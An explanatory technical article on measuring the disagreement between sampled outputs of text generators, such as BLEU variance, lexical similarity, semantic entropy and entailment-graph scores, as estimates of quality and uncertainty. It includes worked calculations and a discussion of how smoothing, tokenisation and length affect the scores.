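# Disagreement between sampled outputs as a measure of quality in text generation

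## What does it mean to judge a text by how much repeated outputs differ?

A text generator turns an input into a text, such as a German sentence into an English one, an article into a summary, or a question into an answer. Most current generators are neural networks that build the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one. If any part of this process is random, repeated runs on the same input can produce different texts. These texts are called *sampled outputs*, and their *disagreement* is how much they differ, usually averaged over pairs. Researchers use disagreement to estimate quality. They trust a translation more when ten runs give nearly the same one, and treat all ten as suspect when they have little in common.

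Judging a text by how much repeated outputs differ assumes that a model's errors vary more from run to run than its good outputs do. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) apply this assumption to facts. They argue that a language model tends to repeat what it learned in training, while details it invents tend to diverge and contradict one another. They compare the prompts "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi probably appears many times in the training text, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability and most runs continue the same way. For John Smith, the probability is spread over many professions, so each run may pick a different one. The assumption can fail for a given input, because several different outputs can all be good and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

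The usual way to score a generated text is to compare it with a reference text that a person has written for the same input. When a system is in use, there is no reference. Translation researchers call scoring without one "quality estimation", and *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. Neural systems can produce fluent sentences whose meaning departs from the original, and a reader who does not know the source language cannot tell. The strongest quality estimators at the time learned from large collections of translations that people had rated, which existed for few languages and subject areas, whereas measuring disagreement between outputs requires no ratings.

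Comparing sampled outputs also requires little access to the model, because it uses only the texts themselves. Manakul and colleagues point out that some commercial services do not show token probabilities, which a checker could use instead, and that a checker that looks facts up in a database can judge only what the database holds. The drawback of comparing outputs is the amount of computation. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, notes that this grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs.

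### Two uses of the signal

A system can use disagreement to decide whether to trust an output, withholding the answer and passing the input to a person when disagreement is high. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) consider this safeguard crucial where errors have serious consequences, as in healthcare. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tried a simple version on AI agents, programs that take a series of actions to answer a question. An agent that answered only when three runs agreed was right on 87–88% of the questions it answered, 6 to 14 percentage points above a single run, and it answered 54–62% of all questions.

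The other use is to choose among the outputs for one input. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) do both in *Wat zei je?*, which introduced BLEU variance as a measure of disagreement between translations. They propose sending source sentences with high disagreement to a human translator. For the rest, they need a single translation. Since they can't average ten sentences as they could numbers, they choose the one that differs least from the other nine, the *consensus output*.

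Disagreement may work for rejecting bad outputs but not for choosing among outputs, or the reverse. Rejecting bad outputs requires disagreement scores that are comparable across inputs, so that 0.6 means about the same risk on a short question as on a long one. Choosing requires only comparisons between outputs for the same input. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* observes that the disagreement score describes a set of outputs rather than any single member of it. Ten very different translations still have a consensus output, which may be as bad as the others.

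### BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR

Measuring disagreement requires a way to score how similar two texts are. Most of the measures used were first developed to compare a machine's output with a human reference. The best known is BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for translation. To measure disagreement with BLEU, researchers replace the reference with a second sampled output.

BLEU counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a candidate text shares with a reference. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) uses the example of the candidate "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". Calculating BLEU for this pair takes three steps.

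1. **Clipped precision.** For each n from 1 to 4, find the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it. Without this clipping, a candidate that consisted of "the" six times over would score 6/6 on single words; with it, the score is 2/6. For the president sentence the four precisions are 6/6, 4/5, 2/4 and 1/3.
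2. **Geometric mean.** Multiply the four precisions and take the fourth root. Here the product is 0.133 and the root is 0.60.
3. **Brevity penalty.** Precision alone would favour very short candidates, which contain little that could be wrong. If the candidate has c words and the reference r, and c is smaller than r, multiply by e^(1 − r/c); otherwise multiply by 1. With six words against seven, the penalty is 0.85.

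The result is 0.60 × 0.85, or about 0.51. BLEU runs from 0 for no match to 1 for identical texts, and many papers multiply it by 100. Swapping the two sentences gives 0.49, so the score depends on their order.

BLEU is a geometric mean of four precisions, so a single zero among them makes the whole score zero. For this reason Banerjee and Lavie warn that BLEU can be meaningless on single sentences. Its designers meant it for totals over a whole test set. "Police killed the gunman" and "police kill the gunman" share no run of three words, so their BLEU is 0 unless the software adds a correction.

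The ROUGE measures for summaries, which Lin describes in *ROUGE*, calculate how much of the reference appears in the candidate. They count either n-grams or, in ROUGE-L, the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. Its score depends mostly on how much of the reference the candidate covers, with a penalty for scrambled order. For the president pair, where the only difference is one missing word, ROUGE-L is 0.86, METEOR is 0.85, and BLEU is 0.51.

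### Where the variation comes from

A generator that always picks the most probable token gives the same text every time, so measuring disagreement requires randomness. *Temperature sampling* adds it to the choice of token. The program raises each of the model's token probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, rescales the results to sum to 1, and draws a token at random according to them. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, and temperatures below 1 sharpen them. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those values at T = 1, move to 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2, and move to 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 1. Manakul and colleagues generate the answer under test at temperature 0 and compare it with 20 outputs sampled at temperature 1.

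*Monte Carlo dropout* changes the network instead. Dropout began as a training technique: it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, which reduces overfitting, the tendency to fit the training examples too closely. Normally engineers switch it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical argument for leaving it on. A Bayesian model does not commit to one setting ω of the network's parameters. It averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by how probable the training data make it:

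p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | data) dω

Here x is the input and y the output. Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, but each run with a new random set of units disabled approximates a draw from the weighted settings. *Bayesian Active Summarization* (2021) applies the same procedure to summaries, running the network several times with dropout on. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues search for each altered network's most probable translation, so all the variation comes from the disabled units. They caution that such approximations are known to underestimate uncertainty. The method also requires access to the network itself, which users of a commercial service usually lack.

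The two procedures matter because outputs can differ for two reasons. One is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Xiao and colleagues deliberately produced it by giving Dutch sentences to a model trained to translate only from German. The two languages share many word forms, so the input looked plausible, but the sampled translations were very inconsistent and partly nonsense. More or better training data can reduce this kind of uncertainty, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025).

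*Aleatoric* uncertainty exists because an input can have several acceptable outputs. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) traces it to several points in the production of a text. The input may be ambiguous, like the Greek sentence "Τρώει", which can mean that she, he or it eats. The task may be open-ended, as when the prompt asks for a story. Even a fixed meaning can be worded in many ways. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the pair "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was pursued by the kitty", which a word-overlap score would rate as very different. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model that has learned the answer can still produce several valid responses.

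A disagreement score does not separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is present whenever several wordings are good. Only the epistemic kind is a reason to distrust a text. Temperature sampling draws from a single set of probabilities that reflects both. Monte Carlo dropout is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty by varying the model, but when two good wordings are almost equally probable, a small change to the network can change which one is chosen.

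Some researchers doubt that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually defined as irreducible and due to the data, and epistemic uncertainty as reducible and due to the model. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* objects that where uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced are separate questions, since stricter instructions to the people who write the training texts would reduce variation that clearly belongs to the data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division too crude for language models. It is still useful for interpreting disagreement scores, because outputs can differ either when the model lacks an answer or when the question has many.

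### How researchers test the signal

To find out whether disagreement tracks quality, researchers give every output a *quality score*, which may come from human raters, comparison with a reference or another model acting as judge. They then compare the disagreement scores with the quality scores. Four invented outputs, each for a different input, illustrate the common methods of comparison.

| Output | Disagreement | Quality score |
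|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.2 |

*Correlation* measures how closely the columns move together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relation. Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the relation follows a straight line, is −0.65 here. Spearman's, which uses only the rank order, is −0.80. Both are negative because high disagreement goes with low quality; papers that report similarity between outputs instead get positive numbers. Vashurin and colleagues consider rank correlation the most straightforward test but not a very informative one, since it does not show how much a user would gain by acting on the score.

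The *retention curve* does show this. Remove the output with the highest disagreement, compute the average quality of the rest, and repeat.

| Outputs kept | Average quality, highest disagreement removed first | Average quality, worst output removed first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Removing D raises the average from 0.60 to 0.73. Removing C next lowers it slightly, because C was a good output with high disagreement. The right-hand column shows the best average any score could achieve. Removing outputs at random would leave the expected average at 0.60.

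The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) condenses the curve into one number. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out the calculation, which compares areas under three curves:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random removal) / (area for perfect removal − area for random removal)

If we take the average of the four points as the area, the example gives (0.733 − 0.600) / (0.771 − 0.600), or 0.78, so disagreement achieves 78% of the possible gain. A PRR of 0 is no better than chance, and a negative PRR means that the score is higher for accurate outputs than for wrong ones. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls a negative PRR "perverse". He and colleagues add up the quality shortfall of the retained outputs instead of averaging their quality, which gives 0.75 for the same four outputs. Small differences between PRR figures from different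 papers may therefore come only from the arithmetic.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires each output to be labeled correct or incorrect. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct output has lower disagreement than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If an output needs a quality of at least 0.6 to count as correct, then A and C are correct, B and D are incorrect, and disagreement puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. If the threshold is 0.4, only D is incorrect and AUROC rises to 1, even though the outputs and their disagreement are the same. Vashurin and colleagues complain that papers have set this threshold quite arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare, and they prefer PRR, which needs no threshold. AUROC remains common for question answering,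 where an answer is more often plainly right or wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how well uncertainty scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

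## How is BLEU variance computed?

When a model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, a researcher can run it ten times and use the variance of the results to measure disagreement. Sentences, however, have no mean from which to measure a variance. Entropy and other measures based on probabilities are also hard to compute exactly, because they require the probability of every possible output, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^89 sentences of 20 tokens. Xiao and colleagues avoided both problems by rewriting the variance so that it depends only on comparisons between pairs of outputs, which they made with BLEU.

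### From variance to pairs of outputs

The variance of a random quantity y with mean μ is its average squared distance from the mean, E[(y − μ)²], where E stands for the average over many draws. Suppose y′ is a second, independent draw from the same source. Multiplying out the squared difference between the two draws gives

E[(y − y′)²] = E[y²] + E[y′²] − 2 E[y] E[y′] = 2 (E[y²] − μ²) = 2 Var(y)

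and therefore

Var(y) = ½ E[(y − y′)²]

The right-hand side no longer contains the mean. We can check the equation with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, which have a mean of 5 and a variance of (9 + 1 + 16)/3, or 8.67. There are nine ways to draw two of them with replacement. Three draw the same number twice and give a squared difference of 0, and the other six give squared differences of 4, 25 and 49, each twice. The average over all nine is 156/9, or 17.33, and half of that is 8.67, which matches the variance.

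Xiao and colleagues treat sentences as points in a space and replace the squared distance between two points with (1 − BLEU)². Identical sentences then have a distance of 0, and sentences with a BLEU of 0 have a distance of 1. For N sampled outputs y₁ to y_N, the measure is

BLEUVar = Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ))²

The sum covers every ordered pair, so each pair of outputs appears twice, once with each text as the reference. Ten outputs therefore require 90 BLEU scores. The formula omits the factor ½ and the division by the number of pairs. Xiao and colleagues left out these constants because they evaluate the measure with retention curves, which depend only on the ranking of the inputs.

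Squaring makes large differences count far more than small ones. A pair with a BLEU of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a pair with a BLEU of 0.1 adds 0.81. The total does not show how the differences are spread. If nine of ten outputs are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them, 18 of the 90 ordered pairs add 1 each, and BLEUVar is 18. It is also about 18 if every pair has a BLEU of 0.55.

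### Dividing by the number of pairs

The sum grows with the number of outputs even when they disagree no more than before. If (1 − BLEU)² averages 0.3, ten outputs give a BLEUVar of 27 and twenty give 114. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Should We Trust This Summary?*, worked with sets of both sizes and needed scores they could compare. They divided by the number of ordered pairs:

BLEUVarN = BLEUVar / (N(N − 1))

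BLEUVarN ranges from 0 to 1 for any N. When every input has the same number of outputs, the division does not change the rankings or the retention curves. It matters when N varies or when someone wants to use a fixed threshold.

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas print two sets of ten summaries that give a sense of the scale. One set, for a BBC article about a hotel executive, has a BLEUVarN of 0.96. Its summaries tell different stories, and one consists only of a closing bracket and a full stop. The other set, for an article about new players at the football club Torquay United, scores 0.38, which they present as a case of low uncertainty. Its summaries share most of their wording, but a defender called Anderson appears under five different first names.

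### A worked example

Suppose a model produces three outputs for one input:

- A: "the drug reduced the risk of stroke"
- B: "the drug raised the risk of stroke"
- C: "the medicine lowered stroke risk"

A and B contradict each other, and C paraphrases A. The calculation below covers two of the pairs and uses BLEU in its original form.

| | A, with B as reference | C, with A as reference |
|---|---|---|
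| Single words matched | 6/7 | 3/5 |
| Runs of two | 4/6 | 0/4 |
| Runs of three | 2/5 | 0/3 |
| Runs of four | 1/4 | 0/2 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.67 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |

The first pair has the same score in the other direction. C shares three words with A and the same three with B, but no run of two words with either, so its BLEU is 0 in all four ordered pairs that include it. The measures are then

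BLEUVar = 2 × (1 − 0.489)² + 4 × (1 − 0)² = 0.52 + 4 = 4.52

BLEUVarN = 4.52 / 6 = 0.75

Nearly all the disagreement comes from the paraphrase. The contradiction between A and B adds only 0.52, because the two sentences differ by one word.

If the model instead produces A twice and B once, one output contradicts the other two, and BLEUVarN is 0.17. If it produces A twice and C once, all three outputs mean the same, and BLEUVarN is 0.67. A system that rejected sets scoring above 0.5 would accept the contradictory set and reject the consistent one.

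### Is it a variance?

The name "BLEU variance" is based on an analogy between 1 − BLEU and distance, but 1 − BLEU is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Its value can change when the two texts are swapped, and its value for two texts can be greater than the sum of the values going from the first to a third text and from the third to the second.

Two texts of equal length, such as A and B, get the same BLEU score whichever one is the reference. If their lengths differ, swapping them changes the precisions and the brevity penalty. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas therefore count each pair twice, once in each direction. With only one direction, the result would depend on the arbitrary order in which the program generated the outputs.

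BLEU distances can break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. In the sequence "the drug reduced stroke risk", "the drug reduced stroke deaths", "this drug reduced stroke deaths", each step changes one word and gives a BLEU of 0.67, so each distance is 0.33. The first and third sentences share no run of four words, so their BLEU is 0 and their distance is 1, which is longer than the 0.66 route through the second sentence. Points in ordinary space cannot have these distances, so there is no mean sentence for the outputs to vary around. BLEU variance still works as a score for ranking inputs, but it does not inherit the mathematical properties of a variance.

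A further discrepancy concerns which outputs to pair. Before they give the sum, Xiao and colleagues define BLEU variance as an expectation:

BLEUVar = E_ω E_{y, y′ ∼ p_ω} (1 − BLEU(y, y′))²

As before, ω is one version of the network, here the one produced by disabling a particular set of units, called a *dropout mask*. The printed formula compares two outputs drawn from the network under the same mask and averages the result over masks, but the sum that Xiao and colleagues actually compute compares outputs from different masks.

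The difference matters because each altered network translates with *beam search*, which looks for the most probable translation by keeping a few of the most probable beginnings at each step and involves no chance. Two runs with the same mask therefore produce the same sentence, which gives a BLEU of 1, so the expectation as printed would be zero for every input.

A standard identity for the variance of numbers clarifies what the two versions measure:

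Var(y) = E_ω[Var(y | ω)] + Var_ω(E[y | ω])

The first term is the average variation within one version of the network, and the second is the variation between versions. The printed expectation corresponds to the first term. Comparing outputs from different masks would normally capture both, but beam search removes the first and leaves the second. An earlier version of the paper, *Wat heb je gezegd?* (2019), presents the measure as a way to detect epistemic uncertainty, which usually appears as variation between versions of a network. The sum therefore fits that purpose better than the formula from which Xiao and colleagues derive it. Applying the same sum to temperature samples from one fixed model estimates the first term instead, although the result is still called BLEU variance.

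*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* applies the idea to an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. It describes BLEU variance as a "hard" measure of the diversity between models, since it compares only each model's single best text and ignores the probabilities behind it. Two models may assign very different probabilities to a translation and still both rank it first, in which case BLEU variance is 0. The paper's main practical objection is that BLEU variance requires a separate beam search for every model.

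### The scale of published values

Xiao and colleagues report BLEU variances in the thousands. The ten translations of one of their Dutch sentences are full of repeated syllables and have a variance of 8,617. The printed formula cannot produce this number, because it sums over 90 pairs that each add at most 1, so the maximum is 90. Using a 0-to-100 BLEU scale inside the sum doesn't explain the number either, since the maximum would then be 900,000 and nonsensical translations would score far above 8,617.

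The paper describes the scaling in two ways. One caption gives the range for ten outputs as 0 to 90, multiplied by 100, so the maximum is 9,000. A footnote attributes the scale to a factor of 100², which makes sense only for an average over pairs and gives a maximum of 10,000. The value 8,617 is possible on either scale, and corresponds to a BLEUVarN of 0.96 on the first and 0.86 on the second. The scales differ by a constant factor of 10/9, so the choice doesn't affect rankings, but it matters when comparing these values with those of another paper.

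The name of the measure does not show whether it is a sum or an average. *DUAL* (2025), which uses disagreement to choose articles for people to summarise, calls its measure BLEUVar but divides by N(N − 1). Gidiotis and Tsoumakas label their two example scores, 0.96 and 0.38, "BLEU variance", although these values must be averages.

| Source | Name | Calculation | Range for ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
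| Xiao and colleagues, formula | BLEUVar | sum of (1 − BLEU)² | 0 to 90 |
| Xiao and colleagues, results | BLEUVar | sum × 100, or average × 100² | 0 to 9,000 or 10,000 |
| Gidiotis and Tsoumakas | BLEUVarN | average of (1 − BLEU)² | 0 to 1 |
| *DUAL* | BLEUVar | average of (1 − BLEU)² | 0 to 1 |
| *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* | X-BLEU | average of (100 − BLEU)² | 0 to 10,000 |

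### Smoothing

The scores also depend on how the software computes BLEU for a single pair of sentences. Post (2018) argues in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that BLEU is a family of methods with adjustable settings, including how to treat n-gram lengths that have no match. This setting rarely matters for a whole test set, because the software adds up the matches from thousands of sentences before it calculates the precisions. It matters more for BLEU variance, which compares one sentence with another, because a pair of sentences often has no match at some n-gram length.

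In an example from *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a candidate that gets six of seven tokens right but misses the fourth has a BLEU of 0, because every run of four tokens in a seven-token text includes the fourth. A and B have a BLEU above 0 only because they differ in the third word. "Risk of stroke fell with the drug" and "risk of stroke rose with the drug" contradict each other in the same way and also differ in one word of seven, but that word is the fourth. Each ordered pair of these sentences therefore adds 1 to BLEUVar, compared with 0.26 for A and B.

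Smoothing replaces the zeros with positive numbers. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven ways to do this. A common one, exponential decay, counts the first n-gram length without a match as half a match, the next as a quarter, and the next as an eighth. It is the default in SacreBLEU, Post's program for standardising scores, and *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) uses it for test translations that often have no matches at all. Another method adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams for n-grams of two or more words. The next table applies both methods to the three sentences about the drug.

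| Smoothing | BLEU, A and B | BLEU, pairs with C | BLEUVar | BLEUVarN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 4.52 | 0.75 |
| Exponential decay | 0.49 | 0.09 | 3.83 | 0.64 |
| Add one | 0.59 | 0.21 | 2.82 | 0.47 |

BLEUVarN falls from 0.75 to 0.47 even though the outputs have not changed, so a rejection threshold of 0.5 would no longer exclude the set. Under all three methods, the contradiction remains closer than the paraphrase. Smoothing does reduce the effect of word position. With exponential decay, the pair that differs in its fourth word has a BLEU of 0.41 instead of 0.

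Xiao and colleagues don't name their smoothing method, but it can be reconstructed from two of their published examples. They report a BLEU of 70.7 for "Nevada has already completed a pilot project." against the reference "Nevada has already completed a pilot." Counting the full stop as a separate token gives precisions of 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, which yield exactly that score. They report 34.5 for "Basically vegan dishes are there for everyone." against "Essentially, vegan dishes are for everyone." These sentences share no run of four tokens, so unsmoothed BLEU would be 0, while smoothing with exponential decay gives 34.6. The paper's BLEU variance values are therefore probably smoothed too, in which case recomputing them without smoothing would give higher values.

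The clearest evidence of how much smoothing matters on real outputs comes from research on programs that write short descriptions of computer code. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) scored one model's descriptions with several versions of sentence-level BLEU. The average was 13.74 without smoothing, and 21.18 or 22.26 with two forms of add-one smoothing. They also asked five people to rate how close each of 300 descriptions was in meaning to one written by a person. This is a useful test for BLEU variance, which also depends on scoring the similarity of two short texts. On single descriptions, Kendall's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.32 without smoothing and 0.54 with the best method, a correction that depends on the length of the text. Spearman's coefficient rose less, from 0.68 to 0.75, and with add-one smoothing it fell below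 the unsmoothed figure. These results therefore support the length-based correction more than smoothing in general.

Software errors can change the scores more than any deliberate setting. *BLEU Score*, the documentation for the widely used Python toolkit NLTK, states that BLEU is 0 when any n-gram length has no match, but version 3.2 ignored the zero precisions and averaged the rest. Shi and colleagues found that one set of descriptions scored 51.98 with that version and 26.32 with the next. This error would make very different outputs look alike when computing BLEU variance. They also found that an error in version 3.5 could push scores for very short texts above 100%, and in some cases above 700%. Because the formula for BLEU variance squares 1 − BLEU, a score of 700% would count as an enormous disagreement of (1 − 7)² = 36, when the maximum should be 1.

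### Tokenisation and length

Before BLEU can count n-grams, the software must divide the text into tokens, and programs differ in how they handle punctuation, capital letters and compound words. Post measured the effect on whole test sets by processing the output of one translation system in several common ways. The scores changed by about 1 point on average and by at most 1.8, on a 100-point scale.

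The effect of tokenisation is many times larger for single short texts. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) compares "calls function foo()" with "uses function foo()". Splitting at spaces gives each text three tokens, and the longest run they share is two. Treating the brackets as separate tokens gives each text five, and the longest shared run is four. This raises the BLEU score by more than 15 points with one kind of smoothing, by nearly 40 with another, and from 0 to 67 without smoothing. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) reports a similar jump for a pair of texts that consist of written labels for signs. SacreBLEU's default tokeniser splits the labels at their symbols and gives a score of 25.6, compared with 10.2 when the labels are left whole.

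Ordinary sentences are affected too. If A, B and C each end in a full stop and the software counts it as a token, the unsmoothed BLEU between A and B rises from 0.49 to 0.59 because their shared ending is one token longer. BLEUVarN falls from 0.75 to 0.72.

Length has the strongest effect. Changing the third word of a seven-word sentence leaves a BLEU of 0.49 between the two versions, and the pair adds 0.26 to the sum. Changing one word in the middle of a 30-word sentence leaves a BLEU of 0.91 and adds 0.008, about a thirtieth as much. A three-word text contains no run of four words, so unless the software allows for this, two identical three-word outputs have an unsmoothed BLEU of 0 and count as completely different. In one of the collections that Gidiotis and Tsoumakas use, the summaries are email subject lines, which average four words.

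Length may also partly explain why Xiao and colleagues found higher BLEU variance for short outputs than for mid-length ones. For German sentences, which their model had learned to translate, the average was 2,580 for outputs of up to ten words and about 1,500 for outputs of 31 to 50 words. They attribute the low values in the middle range to the training data, more than half of which was 21 to 50 words long. That may well be right, and it would also explain the rise to 2,794 above 50 words. But changing one word lowers BLEU much more in a short sentence than in a long one, so short outputs would tend to have higher variance even if the model were equally sure of both. A system with one fixed threshold for all inputs would send too many short sentences to the human translator.

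## How do the choice of similarity measure and the way of sampling change the result?

BLEU variance samples outputs from a network with dropout on, uses BLEU to measure the distance between pairs of outputs, and squares the distances. Researchers have since changed each of these steps. Some changes determine whether a paraphrase counts as disagreement, and others determine whether the score describes an input or one particular output. The number of outputs also varies, from three to about thirty per input.

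### Lexical similarity

The simplest alternative drops the squaring and averages the similarity of the pairs. Fomicheva and colleagues call their version D-Lex-Sim. They run a translation model N times with dropout on, compare the outputs h₁ to h_N with METEOR, and calculate

D-Lex-Sim = (1/C) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} sim(hᵢ, hⱼ), where C = N(N − 1)/2

A high value means agreement, the opposite of BLEU variance. The printed constant C is the number of unordered pairs, but the double sum includes each pair in both directions, so the formula gives twice the average. Ten identical outputs score about 2 instead of 1. The doubling does not affect rankings or correlations, but it matters when setting a threshold or comparing values from two papers.

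BLEU variance squares the dissimilarity (1 − BLEU) of each pair of outputs, and leaving out the square changes which sets of outputs look bad. For example, a set of nine identical outputs and one with a BLEU of about 0 against the rest has about the same BLEU variance as a set of ten outputs whose pairs all have a BLEU of 0.55. But the average similarity is 0.80 in the first set and 0.55 in the second.

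An example from Fomicheva and colleagues shows the kind of variation between outputs that D-Lex-Sim detects. Their model translated an Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika as one about "a silver thread and candle". Further runs with dropout gave translations about a silver bullet, a penny, and a puzzle caught in a chicken's gavel. For a well-translated sentence, the runs differed only in details such as "gap" for "split".

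Dropout can also measure uncertainty without generating any new text. Fomicheva and colleagues take one finished translation of T tokens and calculate its average log-probability per token,

TP = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

once for each of N dropout masks. They call the mean of these values D-TP and the variance D-Var:

D-Var = E[TP²] − (E[TP])²

D-Lex-Sim measures whether the altered networks write similar texts, while D-Var measures whether they assign similar probabilities to one text. D-Var does not reflect how high those probabilities are. Suppose two of these networks give one translation log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.6, and both give another −3.0. D-Var is 0.04 for the first translation and 0 for the second, although the second is far less probable. Fomicheva and colleagues use this to explain why D-Var tracked human ratings much less closely than D-TP.

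In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) applied lexical similarity to large language models. They drew several answers from one model by temperature sampling and averaged ROUGE-L over the pairs, with the same constant C. ROUGE-L avoids the zeros that BLEU gives to short texts, but it still gives higher scores to texts that share wording. For the three sentences about the drug and stroke, ROUGE-L is 0.86 between the two that contradict each other and 0.33 between the two that agree.

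### Comparing meanings

Most measures of meaning use a *natural language inference* classifier, a fairly small model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kuhn and colleagues use such a classifier to compute *semantic entropy* in three steps.

1. Draw several answers to a question by temperature sampling.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, reading both together with the question. The question is necessary because "Paris" on its own makes no statement about France.
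3. Add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster c, and take the entropy of the totals: SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x).

Entropy is 0 when one meaning has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads across meanings. In one example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt the model has about the meaning.

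In practice Kuhn and colleagues use the estimate −(1/|C|) Σ log p(c | x), where |C| is the number of clusters in the sample. They describe it as unbiased, but it gives every cluster equal weight, even very improbable ones. For the Paris example the estimate is 1.20 instead of 0.33, so a single improbable answer can greatly raise the score.

On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions that a model must answer from memory, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, significantly higher than lexical similarity. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 and was clearly ahead only for larger models. Counting the clusters of answers with the same meaning gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question contained 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was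 right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers is equivalent, but some pairs are only partly similar. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give the example of a question about the city whose patron god was Zeus. The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither equivalent nor entirely different. They therefore use the classifier's entailment probability as a graded similarity. They treat the outputs as nodes in a graph, where the edge between outputs i and j has weight wᵢⱼ, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions.

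From this graph they derive several scores. The simplest, for m outputs, is

U_Deg = 1 − (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

The first score is the average distance between outputs, so it has the same structure as lexical similarity, with entailment in place of word overlap. The second score, U_EigV, counts the distinct meanings among the outputs and can take fractional values. It is the sum of max(0, 1 − λₖ) over the eigenvalues λₖ of the graph Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W is the matrix of weights and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. When every weight is 0 or 1 and the outputs form separate clusters, U_EigV equals the number of clusters. It is slightly above 2 for ten answers to a question about which group Roger Waters played in, and almost 6 for ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

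Lin and colleagues tested these scores with 20 outputs per question. The next table gives their results for the model Llama 2. Each number is the area under a curve like the retention curve, with quality measured as the percentage of correct answers.

| Order of removal | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.2 | 78.7 | 44.1 |
| Number of meaning clusters | 91.4 | 83.7 | 57.6 |
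| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 91.7 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 94.0 | 89.3 | 62.4 |
| Entailment graph (U_EigV) | 93.1 | 90.2 | 63.6 |
| Perfect | 96.5 | 96.9 | 77.6 |

The entailment graph improves on lexical similarity by one or two points. The gap was larger for the older LLaMA model on TriviaQA, where U_Deg scored 85.3 and lexical similarity 80.3. But comparing meanings is not enough by itself, since simply counting clusters did worse than lexical similarity on all three collections. Semantic entropy beat lexical similarity in five of the nine combinations of model and collection that Lin and colleagues tried, lost in three and tied in one. They also found the advantage that Kuhn and colleagues had reported for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with OPT, but it did not hold generally.

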